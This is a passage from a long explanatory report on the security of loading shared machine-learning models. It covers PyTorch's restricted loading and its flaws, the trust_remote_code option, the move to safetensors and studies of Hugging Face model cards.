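The first version of a proposed repair, *Fix compatibility with PyTorch 2.6+ and matplotlib >=3.6* (Xyc2016, April 2026), turned off restricted loading. GitHub's automated reviewer, Copilot, objected that the function was meant to load files safely and that the edit would let untrusted files run code. It suggested trying restricted loading first and removing the restriction only for official files or after the user agreed.

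Xyc2016 adopted only part of this advice. The revised proposal tries restricted loading first and, if that fails, loads the file without restriction and displays a warning. This works for the official file but gives almost no protection against a malicious one, because failing the restricted load triggers the unrestricted one. The warning doesn't help much if the code is already running when it appears. Checking against a list of official files, as Copilot suggested, would have kept the protection of restricted loading.

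The proposal was still open in the published copy. The maintainers of An-619's *FastSAM*, an online demonstration, avoided the problem by staying on an older PyTorch. One of them pinned the version "to avoid safe_load error", according to its file history. This leaves the demonstration's code unchanged, but it also keeps the old default and rules out later security fixes.

### Projects that adapted, and the missing count

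Other projects used the change as a reason to become stricter. The maintainers of ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running models, edited two of their programs to request restricted loading explicitly (onnxruntime's *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints*). The edit makes no difference with PyTorch 2.6 or later, where restricted loading is already the default, but it helps people who run the programs with an older version and would protect everyone if PyTorch ever changed the default back.

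Nobody has published a count of how many projects adapted and how many restored the old behaviour. The examples above don't show the proportion, because projects whose files loaded without trouble had no reason to report anything. A search for the error message will therefore find far more failures and reversals than successes.

The closest available measurement is of files rather than projects. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of the popular pickle-only repositories they examined contained a file that the strict reader would refuse. The new default should therefore have caused no loading failures for a large majority of these repositories. The rest still matter because pickle files are common even among recent popular models, as *DITTO* (2026) reports.

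According to PyTorch, the setting that forces restricted loading works even where a programmer has explicitly turned the restriction off. The opposite setting restores the old behaviour only where the code doesn't specify which kind of loading to use. The pharmacy's engineer could force restricted loading on the server and see which programs stop working. A library such as flair would probably fail, but the company would then know that it depended on unrestricted loading.

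### A restricted mode that wasn't safe

Programmers who turned on weights_only before it became the default had less protection than they thought. The security researcher Ji'an Zhou found that, in every version before 2.6, a malicious file could run code even with the option on, although PyTorch's documentation had described restricted loading as safe. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, rates the problem as critical and lists it as CVE-2025-32434.

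The entry appeared on 18 April 2025, 11 weeks after version 2.6 had fixed the flaw, so companies that had upgraded promptly were no longer exposed when the public learned of it. Those still on version 2.5 were vulnerable even if they had turned on the option wherever they loaded a file.

The weights_only option also affected how safe people felt. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a survey in which participants, most of whom had loaded or shared models themselves, rated how comfortable they would be running scripts that load shared models. They were significantly more comfortable when the PyTorch script had weights_only turned on, with a moderate effect (r = 0.42). This extra confidence was reasonable with version 2.6, but with an earlier version it could have led someone to open a file they would otherwise have avoided.

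vLLM's maintainers made the same assumption. To stop malicious models from running code on the server, they had turned on weights_only when the engine loaded files. But vLLM installed PyTorch 2.5.1 by default, so the repair did not work. A second security notice, which Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* reproduces, gave the problem a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and told users to move to PyTorch 2.6. vLLM had the right setting, but another default, the version of PyTorch that it installed, made the setting ineffective.

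Zhou later found another flaw in the strict reader, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026). A malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory and potentially run code. The first public notice, OSV's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), appeared in January 2026 with a severity of 8.8. This time the new default offered no refuge, because the flaw was in the restricted mode itself and affected every version before 2.10:

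| PyTorch version | Default loading | Known flaws in restricted mode |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1.13 | Unrestricted | No restricted mode |
| 1.13 to 2.3 | Unrestricted | Both |
| 2.4 and 2.5 | Unrestricted, with a warning | Both |
| 2.6 to 2.9 | Restricted | The 2026 flaw |
| 2.10 and later | Restricted | Neither |

Even in versions 2.6 to 2.9, restricted loading was much safer than unrestricted loading. Without the restriction, a file can run code by using pickle as designed, while an attack on the restricted loader needs a specific programming error, which developers can fix. But having the option on doesn't guarantee that a program is safe, so engineers also need to check which version of PyTorch it uses.

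Old versions can remain in use for years. In mid-2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the PyTorch packages in two releases of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, as vulnerable to the 2026 flaw. The newer release had PyTorch 2.6.0, and the older one still had 1.13.1, in which restricted loading is available but off by default.

### A missing option in Transformers

A flaw in Transformers illustrates why a default protects better than an option. The library's training code reads several files when a user resumes an interrupted run. NVD's *CVE-2026-1839 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that the code loaded one of these files without setting weights_only. Someone who resumed training from a stranger's checkpoint could therefore run malicious code.

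According to transformers' *Fix unsafe torch.load() in _load_rng_state allowing arbitrary code execution*, every other use of torch.load in the same source file had the protective option. The developers clearly knew about the danger, but because the protection was opt-in, omitting it once was enough to make the training code unsafe.

The omission affected only people using PyTorch 2.2 to 2.5. From version 2.6, PyTorch used the setting the programmers had forgotten by default, so the same code was safe from this attack without any edits. Hugging Face fixed the code in a test release of Transformers version 5. However, the fix turns on a restricted mode that was itself unsafe before PyTorch 2.6, so people with those older versions still need to upgrade PyTorch for full protection.

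### Code beside the weights: trust_remote_code

A model's repository can also contain ordinary Python files, which weights_only does not affect. Developers add them when Transformers doesn't yet support a model's design, because the library needs instructions for combining the weights. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came with such files.

Transformers runs a model's custom code only if the user turns on trust_remote_code, which is off by default. If the user hasn't set the option, the library can prompt them for permission, and an empty reply counts as a no. Users can read this code on the repository's web page, unlike instructions hidden in a pickle. But once they agree to run it, it has the same access as any other program they start.

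In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) searched 2,107,935 model repositories on the Hugging Face Hub for custom code and found it in 36,697, or 1.74%. Nearly two-thirds of those models generate text. The number of new repositories with custom code rose from a few dozen a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen-3.

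The researchers also ran automated security checks on the code. One tool flagged 7.7% of the Hub's repositories with custom code, but about four-fifths of its findings concerned weak error handling, which is rarely dangerous by itself. A search for known malware patterns matched 7.0%, and most of those matches were for a file format used in 3D graphics. The study found a lot of careless programming but no clear evidence of hidden malware. But such tools can miss a carefully disguised attack, and the small share of repositories doesn't show how often people download them.

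### Model pages that tell users to turn it on

No one has published a count of the model pages that tell users to turn on trust_remote_code. Siddiq and colleagues' 1.74% is a rough guide to how many models have a reason to include that instruction, though a page could keep it after Transformers has added support for the model. They also found that the Hub displays prominent warnings about the option, but the code examples on model pages don't include a warning beside it.

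*Free Hugs*, an article by the security company Checkmarx, criticises Apple and Microsoft for publishing examples with the option on. Two examples don't establish how common the practice is, but well-known companies can make it seem normal. Like NVIDIA's sample programs for Cosmos, these examples can act as a second default. If the pharmacy's engineer copies one, the option is on from the start and the engineer never sees the library's question.

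People may also not understand what they are agreeing to. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 online discussions about trust_remote_code and the equivalent option for PyTorch's own model collection. Some programmers thought the option only let the library read a model's metadata, and others confused it with choosing a version of the model. The researchers selected posts that discussed the option in detail, so people with problems were probably overrepresented, and the study doesn't show how common these beliefs are among all users.

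Other people in the discussions refused to run custom code at all, sometimes because a company's policy or the rules of a public leaderboard forbade it. Several asked the maintainers of Transformers to add the model's code to the library. This is the best solution for users, because the maintainers review the code and nobody has to turn on a setting to run it. But adding a model takes time, and people want to try a new one on the day it comes out.

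### Software that turns it on for the user

Some programs make the decision for the user. llama.cpp includes scripts that help developers convert models to its own format. In *model-conversion : add trust_remote_code for orig model run*, Bevenius turned the option on in one of these scripts to avoid the confirmation question. Bevenius thought this was a safe default because users have to fetch the original model themselves before running the script. But users who chose a model may not have read its code. The change affects relatively few people, most of them experienced programmers.

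A flaw in vLLM was more serious because it overrode an explicit choice. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* reports that version 0.14.1 always turned on trust_remote_code for two model families, NemotronVL and Kimi K2.5, even if the operator had turned it off. vLLM's developers had already tried twice to fix similar problems, but those fixes covered other parts of the engine and missed the code specific to these two models. An operator who had read the documentation and chosen the safe setting had no obvious way to discover that it didn't apply.

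Transformers has had flaws of this kind too. In June 2026, Underhill reported in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* that researchers at the company Pluto had found a way for a malicious model to run code with the option off.

CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a milder problem that affected versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. For one kind of custom code, the library saved the file to the user's disk before asking for consent. It didn't run the file without permission, but it left it on the disk even if the user declined, and a later, trusted load might run it by mistake. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, notified Hugging Face on 4 August. When it published the warning on 1 September, it had received no statement from the company and knew of no fix.

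Even when the option works correctly, users who turn it on are trusting a repository whose contents can change. The pharmacy's engineer might read a model's code, find nothing wrong and turn the option on. If the server then downloads the current version each time it starts, it will also run any code added later by the uploader or by someone who has stolen the uploader's password. The engineer can prevent this by specifying the exact version the company reviewed.

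## The move from pickle files to safetensors

PyTorch's restricted loader limits what a pickle file can do, but the file still contains instructions. Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores a model's weights without instructions. It has become the default format on the Hugging Face Hub, although many older models and some new ones still come as pickle files.

### Inside a safetensors file

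According to Hugging Face's specification, the first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of the header that follows. The header is a table in JSON, a plain-text format for names, numbers and lists. For each tensor, or grid of numbers, it lists the name, the number type, the shape, and the positions where the data begins and ends. The rest of the file contains the weights as raw numbers.

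Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* uses GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, as an example. One of its tensors is a list of 768 numbers of type F32, which take four bytes each. Counting from the end of the header, its data starts at byte 223,154,176 and ends at byte 223,157,248. The two descriptions agree:

768 × 4 = 3,072 = 223,157,248 − 223,154,176

The safetensors library stops with an error if a tensor's type, shape and positions are inconsistent, as its source code on Hugging Face's documentation page shows. It also rejects a header that isn't valid JSON or is larger than 100 MB. The size limit prevents a malformed file from exhausting the computer's memory, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*.

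Loading a safetensors file means reading the header's length, reading the header's table of tensors and copying numbers into memory. The format has no equivalent of pickle's instructions for finding and calling functions. If an attacker put the name of a dangerous function in the header, the library would treat it as the name of a tensor. An attack would need a programming error in the library itself, and the format's simplicity makes such errors less likely.

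The Hub can also download only a file's header to show visitors how large a model is. For GPT-2, which has 137,022,720 parameters of four bytes each, this avoids downloading about 548 MB.

### What can still go wrong

A safetensors file can still hold the weights of a harmful model, such as one that gives dangerous advice whenever a question contains a certain phrase. Kellas and colleagues treat tampering with a model's weights as a separate threat that needs its own defences.

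The format also doesn't store a model's architecture. A pickle file can contain a whole model as a Python object, but a safetensors file contains only the tensors, so the code that combines them has to come from elsewhere, usually Transformers. For an unusual design, it may come from the model's repository and run if the user turns on trust_remote_code. Safetensors doesn't restrict that code, so the pharmacy's engineer could choose a model because its weights are in the safe format and still run a stranger's code to load it.

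### How it became the default in Transformers

At first, Transformers loaded safetensors files only for people who had installed the safetensors package separately. With the package installed, the library chose the safetensors file if a repository contained both formats.

In 2023, Hugging Face, Stability AI and EleutherAI commissioned an audit of safetensors from the security company Trail of Bits. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. They found imprecise wording in the specification and some missing checks, which the developers fixed. Without those checks, someone could have made a polyglot file, which is valid in more than one format. A security scanner might read such a file as harmless weights while another program reads it as something else.

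The three organisations already wanted to adopt the format, so they had an interest in a good audit result, but they published the full report. EleutherAI also acknowledged that no audit can prove there are no flaws.

Hugging Face then made the safetensors package a required part of Transformers, so everyone who installed the library got it. In the discussion of that change, *Making safetensors a core dependency*, a maintainer noted that the library would now load safetensors files but still save models in PyTorch's format, and called this "a good first step".

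If Transformers had started saving in the safetensors format immediately, people with older installations could not have opened the new models. According to EleutherAI, the plan was to wait a few months, until enough users had the safetensors package.

Saving in safetensors later became the default too. According to the Coatless Professor's *Transformers Cheatsheet*, the library's ordinary save function writes the weights in that format. A developer who fine-tunes a model and uploads it now publishes a safe file without having to know what pickle is.

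For a time, developers could still set an option to save models in the old format. Version 5 of Transformers, released in January 2026, removed that option. This broke the export function of LlamaFactory, a tool for fine-tuning models, which still passed the option to the library (alm0stsurely's *The Breaking Change* (2026)). The fix was to pass the option only to older versions of Transformers. Transformers has gone further than most of the software in the other cases, because its users can no longer turn off the protective default when they save a model.

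Transformers no longer loads pickle weights with older versions of PyTorch, because the restricted loading mode in those versions could still let a file run code. Safetensors files never pass through PyTorch's pickle reader, so Transformers can still load them on those older installations.

### A new owner, and PyTorch's own functions

In April 2026, Hugging Face transferred safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation and also hosts PyTorch and vLLM. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and code repository and controls the project's governance. Hugging Face's two main maintainers still lead the daily work. Nvidia announced its purchase of Hugging Face five months after the transfer. Because Hugging Face no longer owns safetensors, the format won't become Nvidia's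 property if the sale goes through.

In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project to Secure AI Model* (2026), a maintainer and a Hugging Face executive called the move "an important step towards using a safe serialization format everywhere by default". PyTorch itself did not yet use the format by default, but Hugging Face said it was working with PyTorch's developers so that the library's core might use safetensors to store models.

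PyTorch's core functions can now read safetensors files but don't save in that format by default. According to PyTorch's release notes, version 2.8 added safetensors support to distributed checkpointing, which saves large models from many machines at once. In mid-2026, version 2.13 let torch.load open safetensors files. The notes for that release list no matching change to torch.save, the standard saving function.

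PyTorch (2026) announced version 2.14 on 2 September. PyTorch's *torch.load* documentation still describes the function as loading objects saved with torch.save, and warns readers never to load data from an untrusted source.

A developer who trains a model with PyTorch alone and saves it in the usual way still produces a pickle file. This matters most for libraries that don't depend on Transformers, including many for image recognition and audio. PyTorch may be changing how it loads files first and how it saves them later, as Transformers did, but it has not announced a date for the change to saving.

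### Conversion by an automated tool

Changing how new models are saved doesn't convert the models already on the Hub, so Hugging Face also built an online conversion tool. Anyone can give it the address of a public repository with PyTorch weights. The tool makes a safetensors copy and opens a pull request to add it, which the repository's owner can merge, close or ignore.

The conversion service had to open each pickle file with torch.load before converting it. In February 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that this exposed the service to hijacking.

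*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of the move to safetensors came from the conversion tool. From nearly a million repositories on the Hugging Face Hub in August 2024, the study selected the 1,032 that dated from before the format's release, had last changed in 2024 and contained a model file. These repositories had 4,889 commits (saved changes) that affected model files. Of those, 418 added a safetensors file, and 95.7% of the 418 merged a request from the tool.

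Only about 18 commits came from developers who had made the file some other way. Most of these came after November 2023, and in some cases software may have saved the file in safetensors by default. The study gives very little evidence that developers sought out the format because they were worried about pickle.

Merging a request is still a decision, but an easy one. The roughly 400 merged conversions were also not all independent. The tool made 131 of them on a single day, 27 March 2024. Casey and colleagues suspect that the spike came from a new version of the tool, which fixed the problem HiddenLayer had identified, but they found no firm evidence. One person or organisation accepting many requests at once would produce the same pattern.

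The study's sample probably makes conversion look more common than it was. The study left out repositories that nobody had touched since 2022, but it could include an otherwise neglected one whose owner had merged a conversion request in 2024, because merging counts as a change.

Casey and colleagues also collected 43,596 of the tool's requests from across the Hub. Owners had merged only 13.9% of them, and 83.5% were still open. Although most owners ignored the tool, it accounted for 95.7% of the conversions in the smaller sample. The share they merged rose from 12.7% for 2023 to 30.6% for 2024. Owners merged 93% of the requests made by Hugging Face's own staff.

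Strangers could request conversions of any public model, and many owners may never have seen the result, so an open request isn't necessarily a rejection. Only 27 requests had comments from at least two people, which leaves little evidence of why the others went unanswered.

In those 27 discussions, the main concern was whether the converted file worked. Some developers reported that the file was corrupted and crashed on loading, or that results were worse after conversion. In one case, the new file behaved like the original model rather than the refined version the developer had wanted.

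Converting a model to safetensors is more likely to damage it than the format itself, though the researchers worry about the format. A safetensors file just stores whatever numbers a program puts in it. Mistakes can happen during conversion because some models, for example, use the same tensor in two places, and PyTorch and safetensors handle shared tensors differently. A converter that mishandles them can produce a valid file containing the wrong model.

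### How much pickle is left

The most widely quoted figure comes from Kellas and colleagues, who found in March 2025 that 44.9% of popular repositories on the Hub contained pickle files. They counted repositories of any age with at least 1,000 downloads a month and identified formats by file extension. They took these counts at ten points over about two years, as the number of repositories that met the download threshold grew from 2,296 to 16,661.

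*DITTO* gives a much lower figure, 9.3%, for repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Both studies counted a repository as popular from about 1,000 downloads a month, but they covered repositories of different ages:

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | 16,661 popular repositories of any age | 44.9% had pickle files; 21% had only pickle |
| Kellas and colleagues | Monthly downloads of those repositories | Over 2.1 billion for all with pickle; over 400 million for pickle-only |
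| *DITTO* | 10,023 popular repositories less than about a year old | 929 (9.3%) had pickle files |
| *DITTO* | Pickle files in those repositories | 9,544 |

The 45% and 9% figures cover different sets of models, so they don't show that pickle's share fell that far in a year. The 9% figure describes new models, most of which developers presumably saved with software that uses safetensors by default. The 45% figure includes models from 2022 and earlier that people still download in huge numbers. *DITTO* also checked doubtful files individually and excluded 580 of 10,125 candidates because they turned out not to need pickle. Kellas and colleagues relied on file names, so they may have overstated pickle's share slightly, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap.

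The 44.9% figure counts every popular model with a pickle file, but more than half of those models also come in a safe format. One reason is that owners who convert a model usually leave the old file in place. Casey and colleagues found that 98.7% of the repositories that had used the conversion tool still had their PyTorch files.

The download figures are also hard to interpret because the Hub counts downloads for each repository rather than each file. Repositories with both pickle and safetensors files accounted for 1.7 billion monthly downloads. Since Transformers chooses the safetensors file when both are available, many of those downloads probably never involved pickle. Kellas and colleagues conclude that downloads of pickle models are increasing, but their data don't show which file people opened. The 400 million downloads of pickle-only repositories are a more reliable measure of how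 often people had no safe alternative.

The old pickle copies still carry some risk because an outdated program, or one set to load the pickle file by name, will open that file even if a safetensors version exists.

A newer study may show more clearly how the formats changed over time. At an open-source security event on 6 October 2026, Guo (2026) presented an analysis of 41 formats in 39 snapshots of 10,000 models each. The snapshots included 56,533 different models, each appearing in about seven snapshots on average. Following the same models should make it possible to distinguish old models that were converted from new ones that were added. Guo's published abstract describes this design but does not report any format's share.

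### A loader tailored to each library

Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of repositories had files that PyTorch's restricted loader would refuse, but this figure comes from a narrower group than their 44.9% figure. They selected the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories and managed to analyse 1,426. The 219 repositories with such files had 79.6 million downloads in a month, and only 36 types and functions caused the loader to refuse files.

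PyTorch's loader uses the same list of permitted types for every model, and that list is too short for some libraries. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which makes a separate list for each library. Before anyone opens a model, PickleBall analyses the library's source code to work out which types a genuine model from that library contains and which functions are needed to rebuild them. A model for the text library flair can then use flair's own types, but not a function that starts another program, because flair's models don't need one.

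The analysis can miss a legitimate type because Python lets programs change objects while they run. PickleBall therefore replaces an unknown type with a harmless placeholder and continues. The program stops only if something later tries to use the placeholder, so a model can still load if it doesn't need the missing type.

The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones, including two they wrote to get past existing scanners. It blocked all the malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones, adding about 2.6% to loading time. PyTorch's restricted loader loaded 22% fewer of the harmless models.

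But PickleBall still rejected 51 harmless models. *DITTO* reports that 36 of these were YOLO models, a popular family for detecting objects in pictures, and that some of them use functions that could be dangerous. The researchers also had to edit some of the libraries' code by hand before they could analyse it. None of the malicious models came from an attacker who knew about PickleBall and tried to misuse the functions it allows. A safetensors file avoids this problem because the loader doesn't have to decide which functions to allow.

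### Why people accepted the new format more easily

No one has measured resistance to the two changes in the same way, but published sources show many projects turning off PyTorch's restriction and few deliberately going back to pickle files. Speed is one likely reason. EleutherAI reports that safetensors files load about 100 times faster on an ordinary processor. A program can also read individual tensors without loading the whole file, so if the pharmacy's engineer spreads a large model over four graphics cards, each card can read just its own part.

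Faster loading shortens the time a server takes to start, not the time the model takes to answer, but developers restart models often enough to notice. Casey and colleagues quote a discussion in which someone asked why anyone should use safetensors. A developer replied that precaution was not really the point and that the files "are loaded much faster". PyTorch's restricted loader offered no such benefit, and someone whose files already worked saw either no change or an error.

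Converting a repository to safetensors added a new file without removing the pickle version, so programs that needed the pickle version kept working. PyTorch's new default, by contrast, applied to files people already had, and some of those stopped loading as soon as users upgraded.

Safetensors is stricter than PyTorch's restricted loader. Programmers can permit extra types in the loader, but no setting lets a safetensors file store arbitrary Python objects. However, developers discover this limit when they save a model, and they usually know what the extra objects are and where else to put them. The restricted loader raises its error when someone opens the file, perhaps years later, and that person may not know what the extra objects are for.

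A few people also did most of the work. Hugging Face's staff wrote the conversion tool and changed the default in Transformers, and millions of users benefited without editing anything. Some users complained about problems such as broken conversions, and Casey and colleagues found many questions about loading and saving the files. They selected the posts most closely related to safetensors and didn't report how common each problem was, so their study can't show whether these difficulties drove anyone away from the format.

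### Models and users left behind

The 21% of popular repositories with only pickle files included 29 of the 100 most downloaded in March 2025. Neglect explains some of this, since Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel had published more than 500 of the pickle-only models and could easily afford to convert them. But other models belong to libraries whose loading functions require complete Python objects, so converting the files would be useless until somebody rewrote the library too.

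Even recent models can be affected. *DITTO* counted pickle files in new repositories, and the most popular belonged to an OpenAI model with 7.2 million downloads a month. Others came from NVIDIA and IBM. People who use these files have to rely on a restricted loader or on the Hub's scanner, which had labelled 2,998 of them "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Those labels are a weak guide, because the scanning program that Hugging Face uses wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in *DITTO*'s tests, about a quarter.

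The stricter rules in Transformers can leave users stuck when a model has no safetensors file. In *model weight issue*, krupali4655 asked the owner of the model RS-EoT-7B for help because it had no such file and loading stopped at 0% without an explanation. The user blamed a block on pickle weights in Transformers version 5, related to the 2025 flaw in PyTorch's restricted mode. This may be mistaken, since the user reported having PyTorch 2.6, which fixed that flaw. A safetensors copy from the owner would at least rule out that explanation, and would help anyone with an older PyTorch who really was blocked.

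Some people can't upgrade PyTorch. In the forum thread *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a programmer who had to stay on that version tried to copy ten changes from version 2.6 into it and got a series of errors. Someone replied that repairing such an old version made little sense, and that the flaw mattered only to people who load untrusted models. This programmer could safely load a model in safetensors without repairing PyTorch, but only if someone had already converted it.

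## The Hugging Face model card template

A safetensors file contains a model's weights but no information about what the model is for or where it fails. That information belongs in the model card. Hugging Face supplies a template for the card, and its training software can generate a card automatically. If the developer adds nothing, deployers see only the text that the template or software provides.

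### From a research proposal to a library file

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page document with each trained model. The researchers, most of them at Google, were responding to faults that were discovered only after companies had put models into use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. A single accuracy figure can hide such a fault, so the researchers wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, and for combinations of groups, such as older women.

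The proposed card had nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The intended use section also covered unsuitable uses, an idea the researchers took from warning labels on food and toys. They expected developers to adapt the list to their own models.

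In 2022, Hugging Face released an updated model card template in huggingface_hub, the library that programs use to exchange files with the Hub. Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* introduced the template along with an annotated version, a tool for writing cards without programming, and a study of users. Margaret Mitchell, the first author of the original model card proposal, wrote the Guidebook with two others.

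### What the template asks for

Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* explains each section and marks some parts as optional:

| Section | What it asks for | Parts marked optional |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, funder, type, language, licence | Who shared it, base model, links |
| Uses | Direct use, use in a larger product, out-of-scope use | Use in a larger product |
| Bias, risks and limitations | Foreseeable problems, recommendations | None |
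| Training details | Data, procedure | Procedure |
| Evaluation | Test data, factors, metrics, results | Societal impact assessment |
| Environmental impact | Hardware, hours, location, carbon emissions | None |
| Getting started, contact | Sample code, an address for questions | None |
| Technical specifications, glossary, citation and others | Background | All |

The societal impact assessment covers whether the model is safe for children and whether anyone has tested it for violent content or non-consensual intimate images. The template marks this assessment as optional, but not the estimate of carbon emissions, even though a company building a picture generator for a school would want the safety information more.

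Hugging Face's *Building a model card* states that developers can publish a model without a card or leave out any section of one. The Hub accepts a card with an empty risk section, but it is stricter about metadata, the machine-readable fields at the top of a card. Transformers discards evaluation results that lack a task, a dataset or a metric, because the Hub might otherwise reject the card.

Filling in the whole template is a lot of work. Hugging Face's instructions divide it among three roles: a developer, a project organiser, and a "sociotechnic" who understands how technology affects society, such as a lawyer or sociologist. A hobbyist working alone to fine-tune a model has to fill all three roles.

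### What appears when nobody writes anything

One Hugging Face user published the template without filling it in. The placeholder "More Information Needed" appears 38 times on the page, including in the entries for out-of-scope use, risks and the licence.

Under "Recommendations", the template supplies a ready-made sentence that users "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations of the model". The card doesn't name any of these, so the sentence looks like a warning but gives the reader nothing to act on.

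The template's placeholders at least show deployers that information is missing, which they might not notice if the card left out the heading. CompVis' card for Stable Diffusion's safety checker had similar placeholders, and outsiders had to work out from the code what the checker blocked.

### What the training software fills in

Many developers train models with Trainer, a ready-made training program in Transformers. When they upload a trained model, the software adds the training settings and test results to the card, according to Hugging Face's *Sharing* documentation. In a copy of the version 4.35.0 code that a user uploaded to Hugging Face, the program writes the names of the base model and dataset, the scores, the learning rate and similar settings, and the software versions. It writes "More information needed" under "Model description", "Intended uses & limitations" and "Training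 and evaluation data".

Suppose the pharmacy's engineer finds a model fine-tuned on medical conversations. Its card might give the test score to four decimal places and the exact learning rate, but describe the training data as "an unknown dataset" and leave the limitations blank. The engineer could repeat much of the training from this card but could not tell whether the model is safe for questions about dosage.

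Trainer also adds a notice for the developer. In a Hugging Face card from January 2026, the notice says that the software generated the card and that "You should probably proofread and complete it". The notice is a hidden comment that appears in the file but not on the web page, so visitors get no explicit sign that nobody has checked the card.

If the developer hasn't chosen a licence, Trainer looks up the base model's licence and copies it. This default is useful because it passes on restrictions that the developer may not have read. But it works only for people who use Trainer and can connect to the Hub. Another automatically generated card, for a Transformers model uploaded to Hugging Face, has placeholders for both the licence and the base model.

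### The study of 32,111 cards

The largest detailed study of what people write in these cards is by Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?* Two of the eight researchers worked at Hugging Face. On 1 October 2022, the Hub had 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (42.8%) had a card. The researchers sorted the cards' sections by searching the titles and text for keywords. A mention of CO2, for instance, counted as environmental impact. This method assigned 89.5% of the sections to a category:

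| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Keywords show that a card covers a topic but not how well. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers treated a heading followed only by a placeholder, so the rates may be too high. Many of the cards predate the 2022 template, so the study can't measure its effect.

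The share of cards with a section on limitations fell by about 0.3 percentage points a week, while the share with a section on training rose by about 0.2, so the gap between them widened.

Automation helps explain which sections got filled in. Two of Hugging Face's model-building tools generated 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact, using identical wording. A program can estimate carbon emissions or record a learning rate, but it can't work out from the training run who might misuse a model. So the sections that are easiest to automate aren't the ones a deployer most needs to judge safety.

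The completed sections also fell short of the original proposal. When developers reported test results, they generally gave one score for the whole dataset, not separate scores for different groups. In the cards for the 100 most popular models, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not for production use, but only about half discussed limitations of the data or the model.

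Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, and cards for the 100 most popular models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites another study that scored documentation from 0 to 5 and found higher scores for the 1,000 most downloaded models than for the 1,000 least downloaded. These findings don't show that documentation attracts users, because a well-known company has the resources to write a long card and people would download its models anyway.

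### Adding cards to 42 models

To test whether a card affects downloads, Liang and colleagues added cards to 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee among the researchers wrote the new cards, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The researchers uploaded 26 in one week of November 2022 and 16 in the next. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

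Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group that received cards:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃TP

Y is a model's downloads relative to its earlier average. T is 1 for models that received a card and 0 for the others, and P is 1 after the upload and 0 before it. The estimated effect of the card is β₃. In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for the models with new cards and 2.4% for the comparison group, so β₃ was −0.2 percentage points, or practically zero. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%) for the models with new cards and did not change significantly for the comparison group.

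The researchers suggest that American Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after both uploads, and any general drop in downloads should have affected the comparison group too.

The experiment is better evidence than the correlation with popularity, because the researchers changed the cards themselves and had a comparison group. But it supports only a tentative causal claim. The paper doesn't describe randomly assigning models to the two groups, the positive result comes from 16 models, and the larger batch contradicts it. If the cards caused all of the increase in the second batch, the average effect across the 42 models would be about 11%. Liang and colleagues call for larger randomised studies.

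Even a firm result would not show which part of a card mattered. People may have downloaded the models because the new cards contained sample code, not because they explained the risks. An honest account of a model's limitations should sometimes reduce downloads, because some readers will learn that the model doesn't suit their purpose.

### The section people read early and struggle to write

Hugging Face's *User Studies* asked people to rank the sections of a card by the order they read them, the order they write them and how easy they are to write. The section on bias, risks and limitations came second in both orders, and respondents found it the hardest to write.

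It is easy to believe that describing a model's risks is difficult, since it means imagining how strangers will use the model. The reading order is less certain because the survey had only eight respondents, among them two machine learning engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant. The orders they gave for reading and writing also closely followed the order in which the survey listed the sections. When Hugging Face asked an open question about what they needed to know, three mentioned the model's task, and bias and limitations came up less often.

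Hugging Face responded by adding suggested text to its card-writing tool. It collected passages on limitations and bias from existing cards, especially those of popular models, and grouped them by type of model. If the user doesn't specify a type, the tool offers general text. Hugging Face says this increased the number of cards, but gives no figures. Suggested text helps people who don't know how to start, but it also makes it easy to publish a card that describes somebody else's model instead of their own.

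### More cards, but few new accounts of risk

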